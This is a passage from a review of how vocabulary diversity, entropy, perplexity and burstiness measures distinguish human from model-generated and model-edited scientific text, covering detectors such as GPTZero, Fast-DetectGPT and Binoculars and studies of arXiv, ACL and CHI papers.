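Given these opposite trends, if generated texts differed from human ones only in length, one measure would be higher and the other lower. Shan and colleagues found both higher in generated text, and they used plain TTR, so length alone cannot be the reason. They also sorted their texts into four groups by length and trained a separate classifier on each. Accuracy stayed between 90% and 95%, and lexical diversity was the most useful feature in every group. Entropy contributed most in the shorter texts.

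Their finding that edited text has lower entropy and slightly higher TTR is less secure, because shortening a text would have the same effects. When the prompt asked a model to make the text more concise, word count and entropy both fell clearly and TTR rose. When it asked for more detail, word count and entropy both rose. GPT-OSS 120B, the one editing model that left the word count about the same, raised entropy instead of lowering it. Shan and colleagues checked the effect of length only for generated text. The same doubt applies to the suspect surveys: if they were shorter than the human ones Lin and colleagues compared them with, their word entropy would be lower for that reason alone.

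### Perplexity and prediction entropy

Word entropy can be computed from word counts alone, but perplexity also requires a language model, because it measures how well the model predicts the text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next, and the surprisal is −log₂ of that probability. If the probabilities of four successive words are 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the surprisals are 1, 3, 2 and 1 bits and the average is 1.75. Perplexity is 2 to the power of this average, here about 3.4, which is equivalent to choosing among 3.4 equally likely words at each step. The average surprisal is also called cross-entropy, so it is easily confused with word entropy.

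A text can have high word entropy and low perplexity. For example, a list of the months in order has 12 different words, so its word entropy is 3.58 bits, the maximum for 12 tokens. But a language model can easily predict that "March" follows "February", so the perplexity is low. Shuffling the list raises the perplexity and leaves the word entropy unchanged.

A third quantity is the entropy of the model's next-word predictions. It applies Shannon's formula to the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next word before the actual one appears. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9, so the prediction entropy is low. If the writer continues with "expensive", the surprisal of that word is high, but the prediction entropy is still low.

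### Two meanings of burstiness

In AI-text detection, burstiness usually means how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), the commercial detector GPTZero originally computed it as the standard deviation of sentence perplexities in a passage. The assumption is that people mix predictable and surprising sentences more than models do, so low burstiness suggests machine-generated text.

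A word is bursty if its uses clump together. For example, the name of a data set may occur 20 times in the section that introduces it and nowhere else. *Complexity and universality in the long-range order of words* (2015) compared texts with shuffled copies and found that most words were spread less evenly in the originals. Word counts for the whole text cannot show this, because shuffling does not change them.

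Shan and colleagues use "burstiness" for yet another quantity, the standard deviation of a text's word counts divided by their mean. It is 0.61 for the bird passage and 0.79 for the sensor passage, where "the" dominates. In their classifier, a higher value counted towards a machine author. One study can therefore link higher "burstiness" to machine authors and another link it to human authors without contradiction, because they measure different quantities.

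### What the detectors measure

GPTZero originally used perplexity and burstiness, and computed both with a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, regardless of which model the user suspected had written the text. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) still describes it as using both, but calls it a training-based detector, one that learns from examples of human and machine text. Shan and colleagues also list it among the supervised detectors.

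Zero-shot detectors, which need no such examples, score a text with one or more existing models. The simplest use the average surprisal or the average prediction entropy, but a text can also be hard to predict because its subject is unusual. Two well-known detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, therefore compare the surprisal with the value expected at that point. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) shows that both rely on the same two quantities. The first is the text's average surprisal under one model, and the second is a cross-entropy, the average surprisal that this model would assign to words drawn from a second model's predictions. Fast-DetectGPT in effect subtracts the surprisal from the cross-entropy, and Binoculars divides one by the other.

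| Quantity | Computed from | Changes if the words are shuffled | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word entropy | The text's word counts | No | The classifier of Shan and colleagues |
| Perplexity or average surprisal | A model's probability for each actual word | Yes | GPTZero, Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars |
| Cross-entropy between two models | Both models' predictions at each word | Yes | Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars |
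| Prediction entropy | One model's predictions at each word | Yes | The detector of Wang and colleagues |
| Burstiness between sentences | The perplexity of each sentence | Yes | GPTZero |
| Burstiness of word counts | The text's word counts | No | The classifier of Shan and colleagues |

A suspect paper's low word entropy therefore can't be used to predict how GPTZero or Binoculars would score it. Word entropy and prediction entropy can even rank human and machine text in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues report that human text generally has higher prediction entropy than machine text, whereas Shan and colleagues found that human text has lower word entropy.

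### Local entropy fluctuations

Wang and colleagues set out to fix existing detectors' failure on text that a model writes from instructions, which is how most people use models to write. Fast-DetectGPT worked moderately well when a model simply continued the opening of a human text. Its AUROC, the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, was 0.715 on text from one 32-billion-parameter model. When the same model received an instruction, such as to continue the text for about 150 words, the AUROC fell to 0.515, barely better than chance (0.5).

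Their alternative tracks prediction entropy from word to word. It draws on a psycholinguistic hypothesis that people spread information evenly so that readers can keep up. Models seem instead to concentrate uncertainty at a few branching points, often connectives such as "however" and "thus", with highly predictable stretches in between. The entropy of machine text should therefore have sharper peaks than that of human text.

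To measure this, Wang and colleagues find every point where the entropy is higher than at both neighbours and compute the peak's prominence, its height above the higher of the two valleys on either side. Each valley is the lowest point between the peak and the nearest higher peak, or the edge of the text if there is no higher peak on that side. They add up the prominences, divide by the length of the text, and divide again by the average entropy. Suppose the entropies at five successive points are 1, 4, 2, 3 and 1 bits. The peak of 4 has a prominence of 3 bits and the peak of 3 has a prominence of 1 bit, so the sum is 4. Dividing by five gives 0.8, and dividing by the average of 2.2 gives 0.36. The smoother series 2, 2.5, 2, 2.5, 2 has the same average but scores 0.09.

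They tested the score on seven data sets and five models that had received instructions, trimming the human and machine texts in each pair to equal length. With predictions from a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, the score's average AUROC was 0.871, compared with 0.812 for plain prediction entropy and about 0.6 for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. The score depends a good deal on which model supplies the predictions. On text from the 32-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.887 with Qwen3.5-2B but 0.602 with an older model, Falcon 7B.

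It worked best on answers to everyday questions from Reddit, with an AUROC of 0.974, and worst on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions and answers, with 0.563. PubMedQA is the closest of the seven to scientific writing. Wang and colleagues report that human text dense with specialist terms had entropy fluctuations like those of machine text, and warn that technical writing may be wrongly flagged as machine-generated more often.

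Text length may also be part of the explanation. The PubMedQA answers were only about 33 tokens (pieces of words) long, compared with 170 to 200 in the other sets, and every detector in the study did worse on shorter texts. Wang and colleagues did not vary the density of terms while holding length constant, so they could not separate the two causes. Plain prediction entropy, which ignores the peaks, did better on these answers, with an AUROC of 0.703.

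## Vocabulary variety in text that models generate

Most studies of the first ChatGPT found that it used a less varied vocabulary than people. Most studies of later models have found the opposite, at least for essays and scientific abstracts. The models have changed, but researchers have also changed their prompts and measures, and some of the early results would probably have come out differently with a measure that corrects for text length.

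### GPT-3.5 abstracts in 2023

The early finding also held for scientific writing. André, Eriksen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting AI Authorship*, sampled 10,000 arXiv papers last updated before 2021, so ChatGPT could not have helped write them. They removed abstracts that contained equations or had fewer than 500 characters, which left 2,100. They then gave GPT-3.5 the titles, using one of 60 slightly different wordings for each request, and obtained 1,953 generated abstracts.

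They computed the TTR of each abstract for single words and for sequences of two and three words. For example, the sentence "we train the model and we test the model" has six types among nine tokens, a TTR of 0.67. Seven of its eight two-word sequences are distinct, because "the model" occurs twice, so its two-word TTR is 0.88. The generated abstracts scored lower than the human ones, especially for two- and three-word sequences. GPT-3.5 also reused stock phrases across abstracts. Some five-word sequences occurred more than 100 times in the whole set, and some seven-word sequences more than 20 times.

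Vocabulary played only a small part in detecting these abstracts. André and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the three ratios and four other features. Of the new abstracts it labelled as generated, 98.6% were in fact generated. Perplexity accounted for 71% of the weight in the classifier's decisions, the three-word TTR for 10% and the single-word TTR for only 3%.

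The prompt may explain some of the repetition. A model given only a paper's title has few specific facts to report, so it has to fill the abstract with general statements, which encourages stock phrases. André and colleagues also do not report matching the two groups by length, so the single-word TTR is hard to interpret.

Even then, not every study found less variety in generated text. André and colleagues cite a study of 50 generated abstracts in obstetrics and gynaecology in which ChatGPT tended to use more unique words than researchers did. One of the two exceptions in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's review found a richer vocabulary in generated text overall, but less variety among its function words.

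### Test essays by four ChatGPT models

Kendro and colleagues compared 120 essays by ChatGPT with 240 by people, all answering the same question from the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. The question was whether it is better to have broad knowledge of many subjects than to specialise in one. Four ChatGPT models wrote 30 essays each. The people came from Prolific, an online pool of paid participants, with equal numbers of native and non-native English speakers at each of four education levels, from high school to doctorate.

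The models scored higher than people on all six dimensions of diversity, although one of the six, volume, is just the length of the text. The smallest gap was in disparity, where neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4.5 differed significantly from any group of people. The table gives averages for the dimensions that differed most. Its third column is the average number of types (dictionary forms) divided by the average number of tokens, and its last column is an index of how often a word recurs within 20 words.

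| Writer | Tokens | Types | Types ÷ tokens | Types per 50-word window | Close repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 131 | 0.48 | 38.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 213 | 0.46 | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 263 | 0.49 | 41.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 207 | 0.59 | 44.2 | 5.8 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 313 | 0.63 | 45.0 | 4.8 |

GPT-3.5's essays had a slightly lower type-token ratio (TTR, the number of distinct words divided by total words) than people's. But they were about 70% longer, and TTR tends to fall as texts get longer. Within 50-word windows, GPT-3.5 used almost three more distinct words than people did. A study of the same essays that reported only plain TTR would have reached the usual 2023 conclusion that models have a less varied vocabulary than people.

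The newest models differed most from people. Scores for 50-word windows had a standard deviation of about two types (distinct words) among people. GPT-3.5 was about one and a half standard deviations above the human average, and o4-mini was more than three above it. A classifier that used the four measures unaffected by length correctly labelled 70 of 72 new essays as human or generated. It could not tell native from non-native speakers (44% correct, where guessing gives 50%) or identify a writer's level of education (26%, where guessing gives 25%).

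These texts were test essays rather than scientific papers. The participants answered one question that required no special knowledge and received a flat fee, so Kendro and colleagues suspect that some of them hurried. Scientists revise a paper for weeks or months, so their writing may set a higher standard of comparison. But they also have to repeat technical terms, which the essay question did not require.

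### Abstracts written from the whole paper

In *Like a Human?*, Bagdasarov and Alves (2025) tested scientific abstracts again, with newer models and a prompt closer to one researchers might use. They took 10,393 computational-linguistics papers published after 1999 and before ChatGPT's release, with abstracts of 100 to 200 words. They gave the full text of each paper to GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and asked for an abstract of the same length.

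The researchers measured variety by the entropy of words' dictionary forms, parts of speech, and grammatical relations such as subject and object. The models generally used more varied words than people but less varied grammar.

| Writer | Average length in tokens | Entropy of words | Entropy of parts of speech and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 196 | Highest | Lower than people |
| Llama 3.1 | 230 | Second | Lower than people, but closest to them |
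| People | 164 | About equal to Qwen | Highest |
| Qwen 2.5 | 147 | About equal to people | Lowest |

Longer texts have higher measured entropy, so length raised the scores of GPT-4o and Llama. Length cannot explain why GPT-4o scored above Llama, because Llama's abstracts were longer. Qwen matched people's score with shorter abstracts, so it would probably have scored a little above them at equal length.

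The models' choice of words suggests why their vocabulary is more varied and their grammar less so. Compared with the models, people used more function words, such as "the", "of" and "be". GPT-4o used more nouns, verbs and adjectives, with "enhance", "highlight", "future" and "potential" among its most characteristic words. Two invented sentences show the effect:

> The aim of the paper is to study the effect of the noise on the model.

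> This paper examines noise effects on model accuracy, highlighting robust training strategies and future research directions.

Both have 16 tokens. The first has 11 types and an entropy of 3.15 bits, because "the" occurs five times and "of" twice. The second repeats no words, so it has 16 types and an entropy of 4 bits. A writer who packs nouns together and leaves out articles and prepositions therefore gets a higher score without necessarily knowing more words. If every sentence follows the same compressed pattern, the grammar also becomes more uniform. All three models' sentences also varied less in length than people's.

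A classifier that used 76 features, including these entropies, distinguished human-written abstracts from generated ones with 94% accuracy. Always answering "generated" would have given 75%, because three-quarters of the abstracts were generated. Using only grammatical features (the frequencies of parts of speech and grammatical relations), the classifier still reached 92%.

Bagdasarov and Alves were surprised by the models' higher word entropy and offered two explanations. Newer models may use a more varied vocabulary, or reading the full paper may have given them more words to draw on. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because all the models received the full paper.

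Although Qwen matched people in word entropy, Llama's choice of words was closer to theirs. In the follow-up study *Beyond Lemmas and Syntax*, Bagdasarov and Alves (2026) compared computational-linguistics abstracts by the same three models with human ones. Llama's were again the most similar, this time in topic and meaning. The study's surprisal measurements also suggest that Llama's abstracts were easier to process and spread information more evenly. This fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that models concentrate uncertainty at a few points, although Wang and colleagues measured prediction entropy instead of surprisal.

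### Eight models and five kinds of writing

Shan and colleagues made a much broader comparison, of about 45,000 texts. They collected roughly 1,000 human-written texts of each of five kinds: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, Reddit answers, Reddit stories and arXiv abstracts. Eight models then wrote about 1,000 texts of each kind. The models, two each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families, were all open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them.

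They computed 14 features for every text. Besides TTR, word entropy and burstiness of word counts, these included lexical density, the share of long words, text and sentence length, the shares of vowels, consonants and punctuation marks, the depth of the grammatical structure, and two readability formulas. A logistic regression gave each feature a weight and added up the weighted values, much as Mosteller and Wallace did with the rates of function words.

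Generated texts averaged one standard deviation above human texts in entropy and two above in TTR. If human values follow a bell curve, an average generated text has higher entropy than about 84% of human texts and a higher TTR than about 98%. In 13 further rounds, Shan and colleagues retrained the classifier, each time leaving out one model or one kind of writing. In every round, higher TTR, entropy and burstiness made the classifier more likely to label a text as machine-generated.

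The classifier labelled 91.7% of new texts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It did as well on arXiv abstracts as on the whole collection, but much worse on texts generated by some models. The table also gives the ranks of TTR and entropy when they were among the five most useful features.

| Generated texts | Accuracy | Rank of TTR | Rank of word entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models, all five kinds | 91.7% | 1 | 2 |
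| All eight models, arXiv abstracts only | 92.6% | 1 | Below 5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, all five kinds | 79.5% | Below 5 | 2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, all five kinds | 82.1% | 1 | Below 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, all five kinds | 78.6% | 4 | Below 5 |

GPT-OSS 120B was the hardest of the eight open models to recognise. Accuracy for the other seven ranged from 92.5% to 99.1%. On arXiv abstracts alone, accuracy was 84.2% for GPT-OSS 120B and as high as 99.6% for one of the Gemma models. A high TTR is therefore more useful for recognising some models than others, and the average for all eight does not show these large differences.

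Two commercial models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, were tested in a smaller experiment with 2,500 texts each. The classifier was less accurate on their texts, which might mean that commercial models write more like people, but another experiment in the same study makes this uncertain. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was 97.8% in the main test but 80.7% in a test with only 1,000 of its texts, generated at the same settings. Shan and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly. However, a classifier with 14 weights should not need many texts, so the size of the drop is hard to explain, and whatever caused it may also have lowered accuracy for the commercial models.

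The smaller Llama test checked the effect of temperature, the setting that determines how often a model chooses less probable words. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 and then to 1.0 lowered accuracy only from 82.2% to 80.7% and 79.5%, and TTR remained the most useful feature at all three settings. Temperature can still affect variety. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) measured MATTR with a 100-word window in generated English and Czech, and found that every model's vocabulary was at least as varied at temperature 1 as at 0, except DeepSeek's in Czech. Several Anthropic models were close to human texts at both settings.

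Besides the test with four length groups, Shan and colleagues ran two more checks of whether their result depended on length. Removing word count and sentence count from the features lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 91.0%. Removing the longest tenth of each model's texts and of the human texts lowered it only to 91.6%.

These checks combined all five kinds of text, so they do not show how much of the difference in type-token ratio (TTR) would remain between arXiv abstracts of equal length. Word count was the second most useful feature for classifying arXiv abstracts, possibly because generated abstracts differed in length from human ones or because the classifier needed the length to interpret TTR.

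The arXiv test also covered only abstracts, and its prompts may not have asked for new writing. The sample prompt that Shan and colleagues print for this category gives the model an existing abstract and asks it to rephrase it. If the other arXiv prompts were similar, the 92.6% is the accuracy of recognising paraphrases of human abstracts. Paraphrasing is closer to editing than to generating a paper, so the result is little evidence of how varied a model's vocabulary is when it has to write the content itself.

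### Why entropy added nothing on arXiv abstracts

To measure how useful a feature was, Shan and colleagues shuffled its values among the training texts, retrained the classifier and recorded how much accuracy fell on new texts. On arXiv abstracts, shuffling TTR lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points and shuffling word count lowered it by 20, while shuffling entropy did not lower it.

Human and generated abstracts may still differ in entropy. When the classifier is retrained, it can give more weight to the remaining features, so shuffling a feature lowers accuracy only if that feature contains useful information that the others lack. For example, if a program sorts days into warm and cold using a Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit thermometer, shuffling the readings of either one and retraining the program would not lower its accuracy, although both measure temperature.

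Entropy overlaps with TTR, word count and burstiness. Multiplying TTR by word count gives the number of types (distinct words), which sets the maximum entropy. Two 150-word abstracts with TTRs of 0.6 and 0.7 have 90 and 105 types, so their entropies cannot exceed 6.49 and 6.71 bits. Burstiness indicates how unevenly a text uses its types, and so roughly how far its entropy falls below the maximum.

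Shan and colleagues removed features that the others predicted too closely, but their cut-off let a feature stay when the others explained up to 90% of its variation. On abstracts, which are fairly uniform in length, the remaining 10% may not have helped. The 0.00 therefore shows that entropy was redundant in this classifier. It cannot show how well entropy would work alone, which matters to someone who measures only the entropy of a suspect paper.

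### Why the studies disagree

*Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared 13 models from 2024 and 2026. Early models such as GPT-3.5, which gave short answers, had the highest type-token ratios (TTRs) and the smallest vocabularies. Recent models, which gave longer answers, had lower TTRs and larger vocabularies. These rankings mostly reflected answer length.

In *A Metric-Driven Evaluation of Rephrased and Generated Texts*, Antipova and Horban found a type-token ratio (TTR) of 0.63 in 500 human arXiv abstracts and 0.74 in abstracts that the small model Phi-3 wrote from the same papers' titles. But they stopped the model after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so its abstracts were shorter than most human ones. Some of the difference must come from this limit, because shorter texts tend to have higher TTRs.

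Models still used a more varied vocabulary than people when researchers controlled for length. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) counted 16.2 different dictionary forms per 100 characters in generated abstracts of matched length, compared with 13.2 in real abstracts from 2019. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive writing, scored models on MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, and every model exceeded the human average in every kind of text. Many of the human texts were very short, which makes MTLD unreliable, but emails by people and models were of similar length. Human emails scored 101.5, while the models' emails ranged from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5).

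Changes in the models account for another part. The essays by four ChatGPT models are the best evidence, because the question and the measures stayed the same while the models changed. Kendro and colleagues also cite a study of personal narratives in which GPT-3.5 used a less varied vocabulary than people and GPT-4 a more varied one. But newer models are not more varied in every kind of writing. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of models on English news and found that the words and grammar of the newer ones, which were trained to follow instructions, were less varied than those of professional news writing.

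The news result also shows how much the outcome depends on the human texts used for comparison. Professional journalists, unlike participants in a paid online study, work with editors and have reason to avoid repeating themselves. A model that writes the same way in both comparisons could have a more varied vocabulary than one group and a less varied one than the other. For scientific papers, the relevant comparison is with other papers in the same field.

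The prompt also affects lexical diversity. Abstracts that GPT-3.5 wrote from titles alone had a lower TTR than human text, while text that GPT-4o wrote from whole papers had a higher entropy. These studies used different models as well as different prompts, so we cannot tell which caused the difference, but Antipova and Horban tested two prompts on the same models. Phi-3's text had a TTR of 0.77 when it rephrased an existing abstract and 0.74 when it wrote from the title. For IDEFICS, the values were 0.67 and 0.62. Supplying the source text seems to make the vocabulary a little more varied, though the two prompts may also have produced texts of different lengths, which would affect TTR.

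Finally, different measures of variety can give conflicting results. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports higher entropy in generated scientific text but a higher Simpson's D in human text, and treats higher values of both as greater variety. Simpson's index can be either the probability that two words picked at random from a text are the same or the probability that they differ. Only the second rises with variety. If the software computed the first, the human texts were less varied on this measure too, and the two results agree.

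Pooling texts can also reverse the result. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared collections of about eight million words each and found lower TTRs in the generated ones, both for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words. A pooled ratio can be low even when each text is varied. But *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that human research abstracts were slightly more homogeneous than generated ones (0.101 and 0.098 on its scale). Human abstracts already follow strong conventions, so models may not make abstracts much more alike.

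Perplexity has given more consistent results than vocabulary. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports an average perplexity of 30 for generated text and 40 for human text across 200 samples, which agrees with what André and colleagues found in 2023. Yet gzip, which shortens files by replacing repeated strings, compressed the generated text less, to 59% of its original size compared with 54% for the human text. A plausible reading is that models choose words that are easy to predict from the context but draw them from a wider vocabulary than people use.

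The evidence suggests that most recent models have higher TTR and entropy than human writers in short texts. It does not support treating low variety as a general sign of machine authorship, and the 2023 results for GPT-3.5 are a poor guide to current models. The size of the difference for a particular model and field remains uncertain because few studies have held length, prompt and human comparison all constant.

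### Full-length papers

Almost all this evidence comes from texts of a few hundred words. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared whole papers in *LLM-REVal*, which few studies have done. They took 100 submissions on ten topics to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had a program generate a matching paper from each one's keywords. The model DeepSeek-R1 proposed the idea and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text, one section at a time. The program predicted the results of imaginary experiments and was not allowed to report a larger improvement than the matching human paper did.

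Distinct words made up 43% of the tokens in the generated papers and 26% in the human ones. For two-word sequences, the distinct shares were 82% and 71%, and for three-word sequences, 90% and 88%. The generated papers were shorter, at about 4,600 words compared with 5,500, but this explains little of the difference. If vocabulary grows with the square root of length, which is the assumption behind Guiraud's R, cutting the human papers to 4,600 words would raise their share of distinct words only from 26% to about 29%.

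The size of the gap is a reason for caution, however. A ratio of 0.43 implies nearly 2,000 types in 4,600 words, while Labbé and colleagues counted 2,178 in 10,000 tokens of human computer-science papers. Li and colleagues also report an average sentence of 11.8 words in the human papers, compared with 17.3 in the earlier count. Their program may have split formulas, headings or tables into separate sentences, and such material can also affect the number of types. The comparison also involves only one model, which wrote about experiments nobody had run, so the figures may not apply to papers that researchers write with a model's help.

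A model could also repeat itself over a long paper in ways that do not show in an abstract. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found broadly similar word entropy in human and generated texts, but the generated texts compressed more, the reverse of the gzip result above. They also became easier to compress as they grew longer, while the human texts did not. This suggests that models reuse phrases over long stretches, which a 50-word MATTR would miss, even when their word frequencies look as varied as people's.

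The published literature offers only indirect evidence of how varied the vocabulary of model-generated text is. The suspect surveys that Lin and colleagues studied had low word entropy, but nobody knows how much of them a model wrote. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found no significant break in the MATTR trend in 2022 across 2.5 million full-text papers. That collection mixes papers written with and without models, so it cannot show how varied the vocabulary of a fully generated paper would be.

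## Edited drafts and published papers since 2022

Researchers who write with a model mostly use it to improve text they have already drafted, according to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, and a finished paper may mix passages that a model revised with passages that it did not. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, cite an estimate that up to 22% of computer-science papers showed signs of modification by a model in late 2024. Use has probably grown in the two years since, but the estimate comes from the field where use was growing fastest, and it does not distinguish a light polish from a full rewrite.

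For most papers, how editing changes vocabulary matters more than how generated text differs from human text. Experiments can measure these changes directly, and collections of published papers show whether they are noticeable in practice.

### The editing experiments

Shan and colleagues took 1,000 human texts, 200 of each of the five kinds they had used to study generation. Three open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B) edited every text with 31 prompts, ranging from a request to fix spelling and grammar to "Paraphrase this". Each prompt ran three times, once each with a target of changing 30%, 50% and 70% of the text, which gave 279 edited versions of each text. Shan and colleagues set aside the versions of 20 texts to train classifiers and analysed the remaining 273,420.

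The models did not always meet the target, so Shan and colleagues also measured how much each edit changed the text. They counted the fewest word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the edited version, and divided by the number of words in the longer text. Turning "The filter cleans signal" into "The filter cleans the signal" takes one insertion, and the longer sentence has five words, so the edit ratio is 0.2. More than half of the edited texts had a ratio of at least 0.6, and only 2% had a ratio of 0.2 or less, so most of the edits were closer to rewriting than to proofreading. The prompts are also not typical of scientific work. One asks for "a touch of humor". People wrote only seven of the 31, and chatbots wrote the rest.

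Shan and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's d, here the average change after editing divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Across all the edited texts, TTR rose slightly (d = +0.24) and word entropy fell slightly (d = −0.28). If the changes follow a bell curve, about 59% of the texts gained TTR and 61% lost entropy.

These d values are relative to how much the effect of editing varies from text to text. They are not directly comparable to the gaps of one and two standard deviations between generated and human text, which are relative to how much human texts differ from one another.

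The pooled figures also hide large differences between kinds of text, as the values of d for each kind show.

| Kind of text | TTR | Word entropy | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | +0.39 | +0.69 | +0.50 |
| Reddit answers | +0.62 | −0.29 | −0.43 |
| Reddit stories | +0.35 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| WikiHow guides | +0.75 | −0.03 | −0.53 |
| Wikipedia articles | +0.52 | −0.31 | −0.47 |

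Editing shortened every kind of text except abstracts, so length alone could explain much of the pattern in the other four kinds. The shortening may be partly because the models could write at most 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), perhaps 750 words. Abstracts fit easily within that limit, but the Wikipedia and WikiHow texts are whole web pages, and some may have been too long to return in full.

The abstracts became longer with editing, but their TTR still rose. Since greater length lowers TTR, the edited abstracts almost certainly had a more varied vocabulary. The rise in entropy is harder to interpret, because the extra words would have raised it even if the models had used the same range of vocabulary as the authors.

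### Entropy as a sign of editing

In abstracts, the only scientific writing in the experiment, editing by a model raised both entropy and TTR, just as generation does. Low entropy is therefore not a sign that a model edited an abstract. The pooled figures had suggested that entropy could distinguish edited from generated text, because editing lowered it and generation raised it.

This also weakens one explanation for the survey papers that Lin and colleagues suspected. The papers' low word entropy seemed to fit editing better than generation, but it fits neither if editing affects surveys as it does abstracts. Shan and colleagues tested no full papers, however, and a model could lower a long draft's entropy by condensing it, so editing may affect surveys differently.

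The effect also depends on the type of request. Requests to correct only spelling, grammar and punctuation hardly changed entropy or length (both +0.03) but lowered TTR (−0.30). Corrections can reduce the number of types, for example when "recieve" and "receive" become one word. Requests for better flow raised TTR (+0.64) but left entropy almost unchanged (−0.08), and paraphrasing had nearly the same effect. TTR may therefore fall when an author asks a model for proofreading and rise when they ask it to rewrite a paragraph.

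Some of the pooled results need checking. The pooled value for TTR, +0.24, is lower than the value for any of the five kinds of text. This is possible if the changes were far larger in some kinds than in others, but it is a reason to rely on the separate values.

The figures for lexical density conflict more seriously. The study's main text reports a very large fall (d = −3.10) as the strongest sign of editing. In the appendix, density rises in four of the five kinds of text, and the largest fall is −0.56, in Wikipedia articles. These figures cannot all describe the same edits, so lexical density is not yet a usable sign of editing.

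Shan and colleagues also tested whether their 14 features could recognise edited text. The classifier told edited from generated text with an AUROC of 0.98, and edited from human text with an AUROC of 0.80. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, it caught only 34% of the edited ones. When it had to choose among all three classes, it labelled 32% of the edited texts as human and 6% as generated. EditLens, a neural network trained to recognise editing from the wording itself, told edited from human text with an AUROC of 0.97, which suggests that editing leaves traces that word counts and sentence lengths miss.

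### Preprints up to 2023

If many authors edit with language models, the effects may be visible in published papers. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, analysed 823,798 arXiv abstracts from 2014 to 2023 in computer science, physics and mathematics, measuring lexical diversity by moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) with a 50-word window.

Lexical diversity had been rising for years before ChatGPT, so a higher average in 2023 than in earlier years would not by itself show an effect of the chatbot. Bao and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to the figures for 2014–2022 and extended it by a year. The line predicted an average MATTR of 0.770 for 2023, and the actual average was 0.773, a difference of 0.15 distinct words per 50-word window. The difference is statistically significant, but with this many abstracts almost any difference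 would be.

Some authors' writing may have changed more than the averages suggest. Writing style changed most in computer science and barely at all in mathematics. Authors in English-speaking countries had used more complex vocabulary in their abstracts than authors elsewhere, but the gap narrowed in 2023. This would be expected if non-native speakers used language models more than native speakers did, though Bao and colleagues had no record of who used one.

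### Papers in computational linguistics

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* compares 20,259 papers from 2020–2022 with 17,501 from July 2023 to the end of 2024. All come from the ACL Anthology, the open archive of computational linguistics. The study includes only conferences and workshops that took place in both periods, which limits the change in topics.

It adds a controlled comparison. The researchers asked colleagues and students which prompts they used to improve their own writing and chose ten, including "Refine grammar, tone, and readability". GPT-3.5 then revised 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, using one of the ten prompts for each. These prompts are closer to what scientists use than those of Shan and colleagues, but the comparison used only one model, which is now old.

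Text associated with model use had longer words and less varied verbs, in addition to the higher word entropy and lower Simpson's D discussed in the previous section. According to the study, the pattern for diversity is not entirely consistent. Length is unlikely to explain a difference in entropy between the two periods, because the five-sentence passages averaged about 125 tokens in both.

The researchers used two programs. The documentation for one of them, elfen's *Feature Overview*, links to a 1998 paper instead of giving a formula for Simpson's D. Until someone checks whether a higher value means more variety or less, the finding on verbs is the better evidence for lower diversity, though verbs are only one part of the vocabulary.

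The stylistic features distinguished later passages from earlier ones only weakly (AUROC 0.65), as expected if many later passages had no help from a model. Some changes were also the opposite of those GPT-3.5 made when improving passages. For example, later passages had more function words than earlier ones, but GPT-3.5 reduced the number of function words. Something other than editing by models like GPT-3.5 must therefore also have affected the published papers.

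### Forty-four years of CHI papers

Kosch and colleagues found a much larger change. They analysed the full text of 14,262 papers (115.5 million words) from every meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, between 1982 and 2026. Papers for CHI 2024, submitted in September 2023, were the first that could have been drafted with ChatGPT, so the study compares the 2,262 papers from 2021–2023 with the 4,009 from 2024–2026.

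The paper's main measure of diversity is MTLD, computed on the first 1,500 words of each paper so that length cannot affect the comparison. MTLD rose by 18.9%, from 91.4 to 108.6, a larger rise than in any of the 37 earlier comparisons of three years with the previous three. Word entropy rose by 1.9% over the same words and by 2.8% over the full texts. These percentages look small because entropy is logarithmic. For a text with 8 bits of entropy, a 1.9% rise is 0.15 bits, equivalent to spreading the text evenly over 11% more distinct words.

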